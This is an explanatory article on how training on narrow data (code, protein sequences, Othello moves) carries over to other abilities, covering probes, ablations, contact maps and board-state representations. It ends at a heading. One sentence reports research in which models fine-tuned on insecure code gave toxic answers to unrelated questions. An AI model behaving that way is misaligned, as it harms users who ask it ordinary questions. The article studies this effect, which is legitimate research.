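# Unexpected transfer from domain-specific training to unrelated capabilities

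## What narrow training and transfer mean, and how transfer is tested

In machine learning, transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Much of it is expected. For example, a network trained to translate Spanish usually learns to translate Portuguese faster. Far transfer is transfer to a task that has little visible overlap with the training task, such as when training on piano music changes performance on English prose. Training can also leave performance on the other task unchanged (null transfer) or make it worse (negative transfer).

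Interest in the subject comes largely from models trained on one kind of data, such as protein sequences or records of chess games, that learned more than expected from that data. How much such a result proves depends on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

### How a model learns, and what makes training narrow

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve a numerical score. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay on AI policy, gives the example of image recognition. The network assigns a probability to each possible label, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the correct one. The training procedure shifts the weights to make that probability higher next time, and repeats this a huge number of times.

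Language models learn in the same way from text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. This first and longest stage is called pre-training, and it works on any data that comes as a sequence, including the amino acids of a protein and the moves of a chess game. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

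"Narrow" can describe a model's training data, objective or intended use, and a model can be narrow in one of these but not the others. A network trained only on chess games has narrow data, while a general language model has broad data but a very narrow objective during pre-training. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call such a model narrow just because it only predicts words, since predicting text well takes many different abilities. A coding assistant may be narrow only in its use. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers usually make domain-specific models by fine-tuning a general one, and seldom train one from scratch.

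A network trained only on game records must have learned any chess knowledge it displays from those records. But when a general model behaves oddly after fine-tuning on a small set of programs, the pre-trained model may already have been capable of that behaviour, and fine-tuning may only have made it more likely.

### Three different findings

Discussions of spillover often run together three findings that need different evidence.

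A model can learn hidden structure from its training data. For example, a protein model trained only to fill in missing amino acids may hold information about which parts of the folded molecule touch. That structure shaped the data, and the model recovered some of it because doing so helped with prediction. Strictly speaking, this is not transfer because there is no second task, though it may make transfer possible.

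Transfer in the proper sense means that a skill carries over to a different task, and the evidence for it is a change in a score. For example, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that models with more computer code in their pre-training data generally did better at arithmetic. Researchers cannot tell from a higher score what the model learned or how it represents what it learned.

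Training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics without making it more or less capable. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a case in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and then got toxic answers to general questions. The fine-tuning made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, so the informative comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind.

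### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually support claims about hidden structure with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer between input and output. The researcher keeps the trained model's weights fixed and gives it many inputs for which the right answer is known, such as chess positions with the location of every piece. The probe learns to predict that answer from the activations at one layer, and the researcher then measures its accuracy on new inputs. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, was an early paper to use the word "probe". It described linear classifiers placed at every layer of a network, which did not affect the network's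 own training.

A probe's accuracy can only be judged by comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. One common comparison is an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. This model has learned nothing, but it still passes the input along in scrambled form, and probes can recover a surprising amount from the result. If a probe scores 85 per cent on the trained model and 80 per cent on the random one, only the five-point gap is evidence of learning.

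There is also the danger that the probe does the work. A flexible classifier can memorise its own training examples, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe on randomised labels, which it can get right only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the randomised labels

Belinkov reports that in their experiments linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is one reason many researchers prefer linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a clear example from a parity task, in which a network tracks whether a count is odd or even. Probes with real labels reached at least 0.9997 accuracy, while average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed at chance level, between 0.498 and 0.502.

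Failing to find a property is weaker evidence than finding it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier could not extract the property at the place tested. The property may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

Even when a probe succeeds under good controls, the model may not use the information the probe extracts. The probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show how the model produces its output. Belinkov describes a control in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to extract that property from the resulting model.

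Researchers can address this gap with an intervention, in which they change the model's internal activations and check whether its output changes to match. With a chess model, they might alter the activations until the probe no longer detects a particular knight on the board, then check whether the model stops proposing moves for that knight. If it does, the represented position affects the model's choice of move.

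In language models, changing a property that a probe can read sometimes affects performance and sometimes has little effect. In work that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech and found that a property could be easy to read even though removing it barely hurt the model's performance. They had to repeatedly train a linear probe and remove the information it found, since one deletion may leave the information readable elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* similarly states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction in the activations does not test whether the model needs the property.

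### Ablations with a fixed budget or with added data

Neither probes nor interventions measure whether training on one task helps with another. For that, researchers use ablation: they remove one ingredient, such as a data source, retrain, and measure the effect. (Some papers also use the word for deleting part of a network's activations, which is a kind of intervention.)

Because retraining is expensive, many earlier studies of training on code compared existing models. Petty and colleagues explain that such models can differ in the amount of training as well as the kind. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so an improvement over Llama 2 could come from the code or from the extra training.

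Their own experiment used 374-million-parameter models and two designs. In the "competitive" design the total number of tokens stays fixed, so every token of code displaces a token of ordinary language. In the "additive" design the language data stays fixed and code comes on top. If *m* is the share of code, the additive total is

N_total = N_language / (1 − m)

If the base is 132 billion tokens and half the data is code, the competitive model is trained on 66 billion tokens of language and 66 billion of code. The additive model is trained on 132 billion of each, or 264 billion in all.

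The two designs can give opposite answers even when code has the same value in both. Suppose a model trained on 132 billion tokens of language scores 60 on a hypothetical test. Suppose also that halving the language data lowers the score by four points, doubling it raises the score by four, and each 66 billion tokens of code adds one point.

| Training data, in billions of tokens | Invented score |
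|---|---|
| 132 language | 60 |
| 66 language + 66 code | 60 − 4 + 1 = 57 |
| 132 language + 132 code | 60 + 2 = 62 |
| 264 language | 60 + 4 = 64 |

Code appears to hurt when the training budget is fixed (the score falls from 60 to 57) but to help when it is added as extra data (the score rises to 62). Training on code does improve performance on this test, but by less than training on the text it replaces. The last row shows why Petty and colleagues also trained language-only models on the larger totals. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether a gain came from code or from more training of any sort.

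Their arithmetic results show something like this. When the total amount of data was fixed, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall. When data was added instead, accuracy rose modestly, but those runs stopped at 50 per cent code, so they didn't cover the range where the decline occurred.

The result of a fixed-budget study also depends on what replaces the removed data. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, removed standalone programs from a corpus of ten trillion tokens and replaced them with proportionally more data from every other category, including mathematics. They describe the outcome as a substitution effect. A developer can use this result to judge whether code is a good use of a limited budget, but it does not show whether a model learns anything transferable from code. "Negative transfer" in a fixed-budget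 study may therefore mean only that the added data displaced data that was better for the task.

### Why transfer counts as unexpected

The training score does not directly reward transfer. A network trained to predict chess moves, for example, is scored only on those predictions, so one might expect it to learn nothing else. More than a century of psychological research on people has found that practice mostly improves the skill practised, which is another reason to expect little transfer.

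Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published the classic experiments on transfer in 1901. In one, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, and were told the true area after each guess, until they became good at it. Their improvement carried over only partly to other shapes, and some participants did not improve on the test shapes at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads where two activities share identical elements. According to Fradera (2017), in *No "far transfer"*, this "common elements" theory predicts a lot of benefit within the practised domain, some in domains that have much in common with it, and little in less similar ones.

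*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) tested the prediction on three popular kinds of training: chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, but this may be because able people are more likely to take up chess. Sala and Gobet therefore pooled experiments that compared children and young adolescents who received training with a control group that did not. At first, all three kinds of training appeared to work, with average gains of 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

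The gains were smaller in better-controlled experiments. Some studies compared the trained children with children who did nothing special, and others with children who did a different new activity, which controls for excitement and raised expectations. Music training showed an effect of 0.25 against the idle groups but only 0.03 against the active groups, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For working memory training, the effect fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10, so the evidence on chess is thinner than the evidence on music. Memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by more than 0.4 standard deviations with either type of control group. A study with an idle control group cannot separate the effect of the particular training from the effect of doing more of something. Code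 experiments have much the same problem when they lack a language-only model given equal training.

The null result for music is disputed. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant positive effect. They objected that the meta-analysis had left out near-transfer effects for the music groups while keeping them for the active controls. Their result reopens the question of whether music training has wider benefits, but it challenges the conclusion about far transfer less directly, because part of the correction concerns near transfer.

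It is uncertain how far any of this applies to neural networks. A child who starts chess lessons already has years of other experience, whereas a network begins pre-training with random weights. The common-elements idea may carry over better than the effect sizes do, since two datasets can share elements that no person would notice. Michaud and colleagues built a toy case in which networks had to report whether 16 selected bits in a string held an odd or even number of ones. Trained on that problem alone, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier problems that were parts of the harder one, each covering four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 succeeded. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars, for example, work without training on a broad corpus of text.

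Transfer matters in practice to people who want narrow systems instead of general ones. Aguirre proposes that governments block the development of autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI and that developers build controllable "Tool AI" instead. He defines narrow AI partly by its lack of transfer and its predictable scope. If narrow training regularly produced abilities or behaviour outside its subject, a system's training data would be a poor guide to what it can do, and regulators would have to test for those abilities and behaviours.

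## Protein models that learn which parts of a protein touch

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one letter for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, so amino acids that are far apart in the string can end up next to each other. A contact map is a grid with a row and a column for every position in the chain and a mark wherever two positions touch, usually meaning they are within 8 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Contacts between positions at least 24 letters apart, which researchers call long-range contacts, help most in working out the overall shape.

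Since about 2019, several groups have trained language models on protein sequences, with no information about shape, and then found that the models contained contact maps, which show which parts of a protein touch. Biologists could already extract contacts from sequences with a much simpler method, which makes the result less mysterious.

### Why touching positions mutate together

Related species have versions of the same protein that descend from a common ancestor. Software can line up these versions so that matching positions share a column, producing a multiple sequence alignment. Here is an invented example with four sequences and six positions.

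| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | A | K | L | G | E | T |
| Species B | A | K | V | G | E | T |
| Species C | A | E | L | G | K | T |
| Species D | A | E | V | G | K | T |

K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E for glutamate, which is negatively charged. Suppose that positions 2 and 5 touch and that the attraction between them helps hold the fold together. If only position 2 mutates, from K to E, two negative charges sit side by side. The protein may then fold badly, and natural selection tends to remove the mutation. A second mutation, from E to K at position 5, restores the attraction. The surviving sequences therefore nearly always have K at one of these positions and E at the other.

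In the table, K fills position 2 in half of the sequences, and E fills position 5 in half. If the two columns varied independently, a quarter of the sequences would have both, but half of them do. Position 3 also varies, between L and V, but K at position 2 appears with L at position 3 in a quarter of the sequences, as expected if the two positions vary independently.

Counting pairs does not work well on real proteins, because correlations spread. If position 2 touches position 5, and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 will also tend to change together even though they never meet. Potts models, which come from statistical physics, separate the direct links from the indirect ones. A Potts model gives every possible sequence x a probability:

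P(x) ∝ exp[ Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ J_ij(x_i, x_j) ]

The h terms, one for each position, describe which amino acids that position favours. Each J term, J_ij, is a 20-by-20 table that scores every combination of amino acids at positions i and j. Because the fitting procedure adjusts all the tables together, large entries in the tables for position pairs 2–5 and 5–9 can account for the correlation between positions 2 and 9, and the table for 2–9 stays close to zero. To turn the tables into a contact map, researchers square the entries of each table, add up the squares and take the square root. They then correct for positions that score highly with every other position.

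In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) trace the approach to a 1999 proposal that other groups revived in 2008 and 2009. By 2011 researchers were using contacts from Potts models as constraints to fold simulated protein chains. They could therefore infer contacts from sequences without a neural network or any solved structures. But each Potts model covers only one family of related proteins and needs an alignment with many members to work well.

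### Filling in missing letters

Most of the protein language models in this section learn by masked prediction. Software hides some of the letters in a sequence, and the network assigns a probability to each amino acid that could fill each gap. Suppose the software hides position 5 in the first toy sequence, leaving AKLG?T. A network that has learned the link between positions 2 and 5 can use the K at position 2 to predict an E.

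As Rao and colleagues point out, a common way of fitting Potts models predicts each position of an aligned sequence from all the others, and masked prediction generalises this by hiding several positions at once. The language model also works on unaligned sequences from every family, with one set of weights for all of them. In both cases, knowing the contacts improves the training score, so researchers had good reason to expect that a large enough network would learn them.

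*Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (Rives, Meier and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2019) was the first study of this kind to use Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Rives and colleagues trained a series of development models on the 250 million sequences in the title, which contain 86 billion amino acids. Their contact figures come from other models, trained on less repetitive collections called UniRef.

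The researchers used known structures to train a linear probe that predicts contacts from the activations at pairs of positions. They then tested the probe on protein families that were not in its training data. For a protein of length L, they took the L highest-scoring long-range pairs and counted how many were real contacts.

| Source of the predicted contacts | Precision, in per cent |
|---|---|
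| Untrained Transformer, 34 layers | 8.7 |
| The same Transformer trained on UniRef100 | 28.3 |
| The same Transformer trained on UniRef50 | 43.9 |
| ESM-1b, an improved model with 650 million parameters | 49.2 |
| Potts model | 32.7 |

The untrained control network shows that very little of the result comes from the architecture or the probe alone. Training on UniRef50 instead of UniRef100 raised precision by more than 15 points in a network of the same size. UniRef50 groups sequences that are at least 50 per cent identical and keeps one from each group, so it contains far fewer near-duplicates. ESM-1b still reached 42.8 per cent when the test proteins had folds that were missing from the probe's training set.

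The comparison with the Potts model was somewhat uneven, however, because the probe was trained on thousands of solved structures and the Potts model used none.

### Contacts in the attention weights

A Transformer passes information between positions in a sequence through attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights, summing to 1, that determine how much every position contributes to the next layer's description of that one. For a protein of length L, each head therefore produces an L-by-L table of weights, the same shape as a contact map.

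Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared the two kinds of table in five protein models. They measured how often strong attention weights, those above 0.3, linked positions in contact. In each model's best head, the share was between 44.5 and 63.2 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent among all pairs. The highest figure came from the largest model, which had 420 million parameters and was also trained on the most sequences, 2.1 billion. Because the best of many heads will score well partly by chance, they corrected for the number of heads and compared the results with shuffled attention weights. They describe their analysis as purely associative because they did not test whether the models' predictions depend on these heads.

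Rao and colleagues then built a contact predictor from the attention weights of ESM-1b, which has 660 heads. The predictor adds up the heads' tables, each multiplied by a single weight, and leaves the language model unchanged. They chose these multipliers using just 20 proteins of known structure and tested the predictor on 14,842 others. Its precision on the top L long-range pairs was 41.1 per cent. Gremlin, a leading Potts method, reached 39.3 per cent with carefully built alignments and 31.3 per cent with only the sequences in ESM-1b's training set.

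A classifier trained on just one labelled protein scored 39.2 per cent in the main test, about the same as Gremlin, though the result depended heavily on which protein was used. Over 100 repetitions with different proteins, the average was 35.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, which fell to 0.3 with 20 proteins. A handful of examples could not teach a classifier with 660 adjustable weights how proteins fold in general, so most of the information must already have been in the attention weights. Success with a probe trained on thousands of structures would be much weaker evidence of this.

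Contact precision rose steadily during pre-training as the models got better at filling in letters. A 12-layer model and a 34-layer model had the same contact precision when they were equally good at filling in letters. Larger models ended with higher precision (13.2 per cent with 6 layers, 23.7 with 12 and 34.7 with 34), apparently because they became better at the training task. ESM-1b had about as many parameters as the 34-layer model and gained a further six points from better training settings and design changes.

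Results also varied a good deal around the average, and ESM-1b beat Gremlin on only 55 per cent of the test proteins. It had a clear advantage on families with fewer than 1,000 known members, which provide little data for a Potts model, but it too tended to do better on proteins with many relatives in its training data.

### ESM-2 and the categorical Jacobian

The next model in the series was ESM-2. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, all trained on UniRef50. ESM-2 became widely known through ESMFold, which predicts the position of every atom in a protein from a single sequence. Only part of ESMFold learned from sequences alone, although it is often cited as a language model that learned to fold proteins. It passes ESM-2's activations to a second network, the folding trunk, which Meta's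 researchers trained on known three-dimensional structures.

ESM-2 also comes with a contact predictor like the one Rao and colleagues built, again trained on known contacts. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses no structural labels. They called it the categorical Jacobian, after the table of derivatives in calculus that records how each output of a function responds to each input.

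1. Give the model the original sequence and record its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position.
2. Change the amino acid at one position, i, to another amino acid, a. Run the model again and subtract the original scores from the new ones.
3. Store the differences as J(i, a, j, b), the change in the score of amino acid b at position j when position i becomes a.
4. Repeat this for every amino acid at every position.
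5. For each pair of positions, take the table of 20 by 20 differences. Centre the numbers around zero, average the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i, and then square, add and take the root, as with a Potts model.
6. Apply the same correction for positions that score highly with everything, and rank the pairs.

In the toy protein, changing position 2 from K to E should raise the score of K at position 5 and lower the score of E there. Changing position 3 from L to V should not affect the scores at position 5. For a protein with 100 amino acids, the full procedure takes about 2,000 runs and produces four million numbers.

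Applying the same steps to a Potts model recovers its J tables exactly, so the method allows a direct comparison. It also shows more than attention weights or a probe, because it changes the input and measures the effect on the model's output. If the Jacobian links two positions, the model's prediction at one depends on the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Jacobian method on 1,431 proteins, all from families with more than 1,000 known sequences. They counted the top L/2 pairs and used a looser definition of contact (10 ångströms), so their figures are higher than the earlier ones. The Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had a precision of 0.80. A linear coevolution model, a close relative of the Potts model, scored 0.67 with a full alignment for each family. The supervised contact predictor scored 0.87, so labels still helped a little.

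### Stored statistics or the physics of folding

Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 predicts contacts from one sequence without having learned how physical forces fold a chain. They point out that it does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, whereas a model of the physics would not depend on relatives.

Zhang and colleagues also examined isoforms, which are alternative versions of a protein from the same gene. Some lack a piece from the middle of a folded region. One isoform of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the full protein's helices. ESMFold predicted that the rest would keep its usual shape almost exactly, to within 0.81 ångströms. That shape would expose a patch of water-avoiding amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so the researchers consider it improbable. They found the same pattern across 18 isoforms. Nobody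 had measured the real shapes of these isoforms, so the errors are likely but unconfirmed. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, made the same apparent mistake with an alignment as its input, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to language models.

Another possibility is that ESM-2 recognises the whole protein family and recalls its contact map. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two touching segments of 11 amino acids each. They then revealed more amino acids and checked when ESM-2 predicted the contact again. Revealing those next to the segments worked roughly three times as well as revealing the same number at random positions. For segments close together in the chain, about 16 extra amino acids on each side were enough in half of the cases. The change was often sudden. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact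 between two helices with 13 extra amino acids on each side, and the complete contact with 14.

They concluded that the model stores statistics about pairs of motifs, short stretches of sequence that recur in many proteins and tend to interact. When both motifs appear at a suitable distance, the model predicts contacts between them. The experiment shows that the model can predict contacts without most of the protein's sequence. It does not completely rule out stored families because, as they concede, a long enough stretch of neighbouring letters might also help a model recognise the whole protein.

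A rough calculation makes the idea more plausible. Storing a table for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families, with an average length of 256, would take about 261 billion numbers. If each position needs tables for only about four partners, the total falls to around 4 billion. ESM-2's improvement levels off at a similar size, about 3 billion parameters. The match may be a coincidence, since networks do not store one number per parameter, but the calculation shows that a model of this size could hold the statistics for most known families.

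### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, challenged the idea that the models work like coevolution methods at all. They chose a random rule for renaming the amino acids, such as "every K becomes W, every E becomes H", and applied it to every sequence in a family.

The renaming removes no information from an alignment. In the toy example, positions 2 and 5 would hold W with H or H with W, and each combination would still appear in half of the sequences. In a Potts model, the renaming only reorders the rows and columns of each J table. The sum of the squared entries stays the same, so the contact map cannot change. Batra and Keluskar prove this for two common ways of fitting the model. The proof requires that the fitting procedure treat all amino acids alike and that the symbol for a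 gap in the alignment keep its meaning.

The language models failed the test. Batra and Keluskar took the top L/2 contacts predicted for the original sequence and measured what share the model also predicted after the renaming. They also tried a milder renaming that swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as K with R (both positively charged).

| Model | All 20 letters renamed at random | Swaps within similar groups |
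|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ESM-2 figures are averages over nine proteins, and those for the other two language models are over four and three. An overlap of 0.015 is about what chance would give. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the similar-group rule moves only 15 letters and leaves the five without a close partner unchanged. But Batra and Keluskar also tried a rule that moved 14 to 16 letters into different groups, and the overlap was 0.026. The chemistry of the swaps therefore matters far more than the number of letters swapped.

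Another experiment tested whether changing so many positions would be enough to confuse the model. In cytochrome c, a protein with 104 amino acids, 76 were replaced with chemically similar ones, and ESM-2 kept 0.699 of its contacts. With random amino acids at the same 76 positions, the overlap fell to 0.013. So ESM-2 can handle a heavily edited sequence if the replacements are chemically similar, but how well it does varies a lot between proteins. Similar replacements preserved 0.675 of the contacts in ubiquitin but only 0.071 in protein G.

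Larger models were no better at the full renaming. On four proteins, the overlap was 0.042 for the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 and 0.035 for the 3-billion-parameter version. However, swaps within groups of similar amino acids did less harm in larger models, which suggests that these models had learned more about amino-acid chemistry.

Batra and Keluskar argue that the unfamiliarity of renamed sequences cannot fully explain the loss of contacts. These sequences look like nothing in the training data, and neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliarity, measured by how much the renaming lowered the probability that the model gave to the sequence, was strongly related to the loss of contacts (a rank correlation of −0.70). But it stopped rising once six letters had changed, while ESM-2's overlap kept falling from 0.354 to 0.015. With similar-group swaps, unfamiliarity kept rising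 and most of the contacts survived.

This answers the objection only in part, because a measure that has reached its limit can't show that a sequence has become even stranger. The comparison with Potts models is also uneven. Researchers fit a new Potts model to the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 has to use what it learned from the natural alphabet. Someone who can't read English in a substitution cipher may still know English grammar very well. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that a model trained on renamed sequences might pass their test. It very probably would, since random initial weights don't systematically favor any letter.

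The work of Zhang and colleagues helps interpret this result. ESM-2 receives one sequence at a time, and a single sequence contains no covariation to analyse. Any coevolutionary statistics it uses must already be stored in its weights, in terms of particular letters in particular surroundings, so renaming the letters makes them useless. The test is therefore evidence against the model calculating covariation from its input, but it is compatible with the model looking up covariation it learned during training.

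MSA Transformer's result is harder to defend, because the model takes a whole alignment as input and the covariation is still there after the renaming. It still lost most of its predicted contacts. Its overlap of 0.147 is several times the overlap expected by chance for proteins of that length, so a small part of its predictions may come from the alignment's statistics and the rest from familiar letters.

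### New proteins, larger models and more data

If the models look up stored statistics, they should do worse on proteins without close relatives in the training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, collected 553 structures that appeared since September 2022, after ESM-2's training data cut-off. He removed every protein that closely resembled a known sequence, which left 56. He then excluded the short ones and used ten others to choose attention heads, leaving 29 test proteins.

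The Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 had a precision of 0.733 on 200 proteins from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, but 0.369 on the 29 new proteins. Averaging the ten best attention heads gave a higher precision on the new proteins, 0.459, though this was also about 30 points lower than on the benchmark proteins. Averaging the heads takes one run of the model, while the Jacobian takes 19 runs for every amino acid in the protein.

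Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap between training and test data, because the new proteins were probably harder as well. The two sets also used slightly different definitions of contact. On the other hand, his filter compared sequences, not folds, so some of the new proteins may have had familiar shapes. With only 29 proteins, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a precision of 0.37 or 0.46 is far above chance. The models learned something that carries over to new sequences, though earlier benchmarks probably exaggerated how much carries over.

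Model size mattered less on the new proteins too. When Thorstenson averaged attention heads, the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 beat the 650-million-parameter version by about 2.8 points on the older benchmark, but on the new proteins the two scored 0.463 and 0.459. He attributes part of the larger model's usual advantage to memorisation. Zhang and colleagues chose the 3-billion-parameter model because the 15-billion-parameter version performed about the same.

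The training objective may matter more than size. Thorstenson also tested ProGen2, which predicts the next amino acid from the ones before it. Its largest version has 6.4 billion parameters, but its best attention head reached 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The models also differ in several other ways, including training data, so the objective is only one possible cause.

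Protein models can also predict the effects of mutations without being trained to. To test this, researchers make thousands of mutants in the laboratory, measure how well each one works, and check whether the model gives lower probabilities to the damaged ones. This ability also depends on the model seeing the same amino acid letters it was trained on. When Batra and Keluskar renamed all the amino acids, the rank correlation between ESM-2's predictions and the measurements fell by 0.52 on average.

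In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) studied whether more sequences improve these predictions. They used 14 versions of AMPLIFY, trained on yearly snapshots of the UniRef100 database from 2011 to 2024, and tested them on 213 sets of laboratory measurements. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained another billion sequences, and in the best year the average rank correlation was only 0.38. A simple regression on the model's activations, fitted to laboratory measurements for a tenth of the mutants, reached 0.52.

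Predictions did improve for some proteins. For beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. Results generally improved with later snapshots for proteins with many known relatives, while those with few showed weak or declining trends. Because the results still changed with each addition, Spinner and colleagues concluded that the models had not reached saturation. All their models had 120 million parameters, so the study cannot identify a model size beyond which performance on this task stops improving. It does show that a growing database does not guarantee better predictions, which agrees with the improvement Rives and colleagues got by removing near-duplicates.

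### How far "structure without supervision" is justified

For contact maps, the phrase is accurate. The Jacobian uses no labels, and Rao and colleagues also tested the attention method without measured structures. They chose the weights for the attention heads using contacts that Gremlin had predicted from alignments. Precision was 39.9 per cent, about one percentage point below the version that used 20 measured structures.

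A contact map records which positions are close, but a full structure also includes the exact distances, the angles and the placement of individual atoms. ESMFold predicts these details, and it learned to do so by training on structures that laboratories had already solved.

"Without supervision" means only that nobody labelled the data. Natural selection had already removed most of the sequences that fold badly, so the surviving ones contain evidence about shape. A model could not learn contacts from random strings of amino acids. The evidence comes from comparing related proteins, so it is weakest for proteins with few relatives, including most proteins that engineers design from scratch.

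## Othello and chess models that track the board

Two amino acids that touch in one protein usually touch in its relatives too, so a model can store the contacts and look them up. Lookup is harder in a board game because the position changes with every move, and most games soon reach positions that no recorded game contains. A network trained on game records must either work out the position from the moves or predict well without it. Researchers can check which it does because software can compute the true position after any list of moves.

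In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues showed that language models trained on chess moves learn to predict legal moves, but they did not examine how the network represents the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined this in Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Othello-GPT became a standard example in debates about world models, meaning internal representations of the state and rules of the process that produced the data.

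### Why the moves alone do not show the board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4.

| Move | Disc that flips | D5 afterwards | C6 afterwards |
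|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | white | empty |
| Black plays C5 | D5 | black | empty |
| White plays C6 | D5 | white | white |
| Black plays C7 | C6 | white | black |

The model's input for this game is "C5, C6, C7". White placed the disc on C6, but it is now black. D5 has changed colour twice, although it does not appear in the input. If Black had played D6 instead of C7, C6 would still be white and D5 would be black.

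These colours determine which moves White can make next. After C7, White can play B7, which traps the black disc on C6 between B7 and D5. After D6, B7 is illegal because C6 is already white. So the model needs some equivalent of the colour of C6 to predict legal moves, because a list of occupied squares is not enough.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

Othello-GPT is a small Transformer with eight layers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours or whose turn it is. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games between people, from a collection of about 140,000.

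On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and retrained it. Its error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. The retrained model could not have memorised sequences that opened with C5, though it may have seen some of the test positions, since different moves can lead to the same board.

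Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest percentage error across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The non-linear probe did badly on the untrained network, so most of the improvement must come from what Othello-GPT learned.

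To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited it. They gave the model part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original colour. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

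Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the researchers edited its activations, compared with 2.68 without the edits. When they edited the activations to represent boards that cannot arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in the training data, so the model was not reproducing moves from similar games.

### A linear code of "mine, yours, empty"

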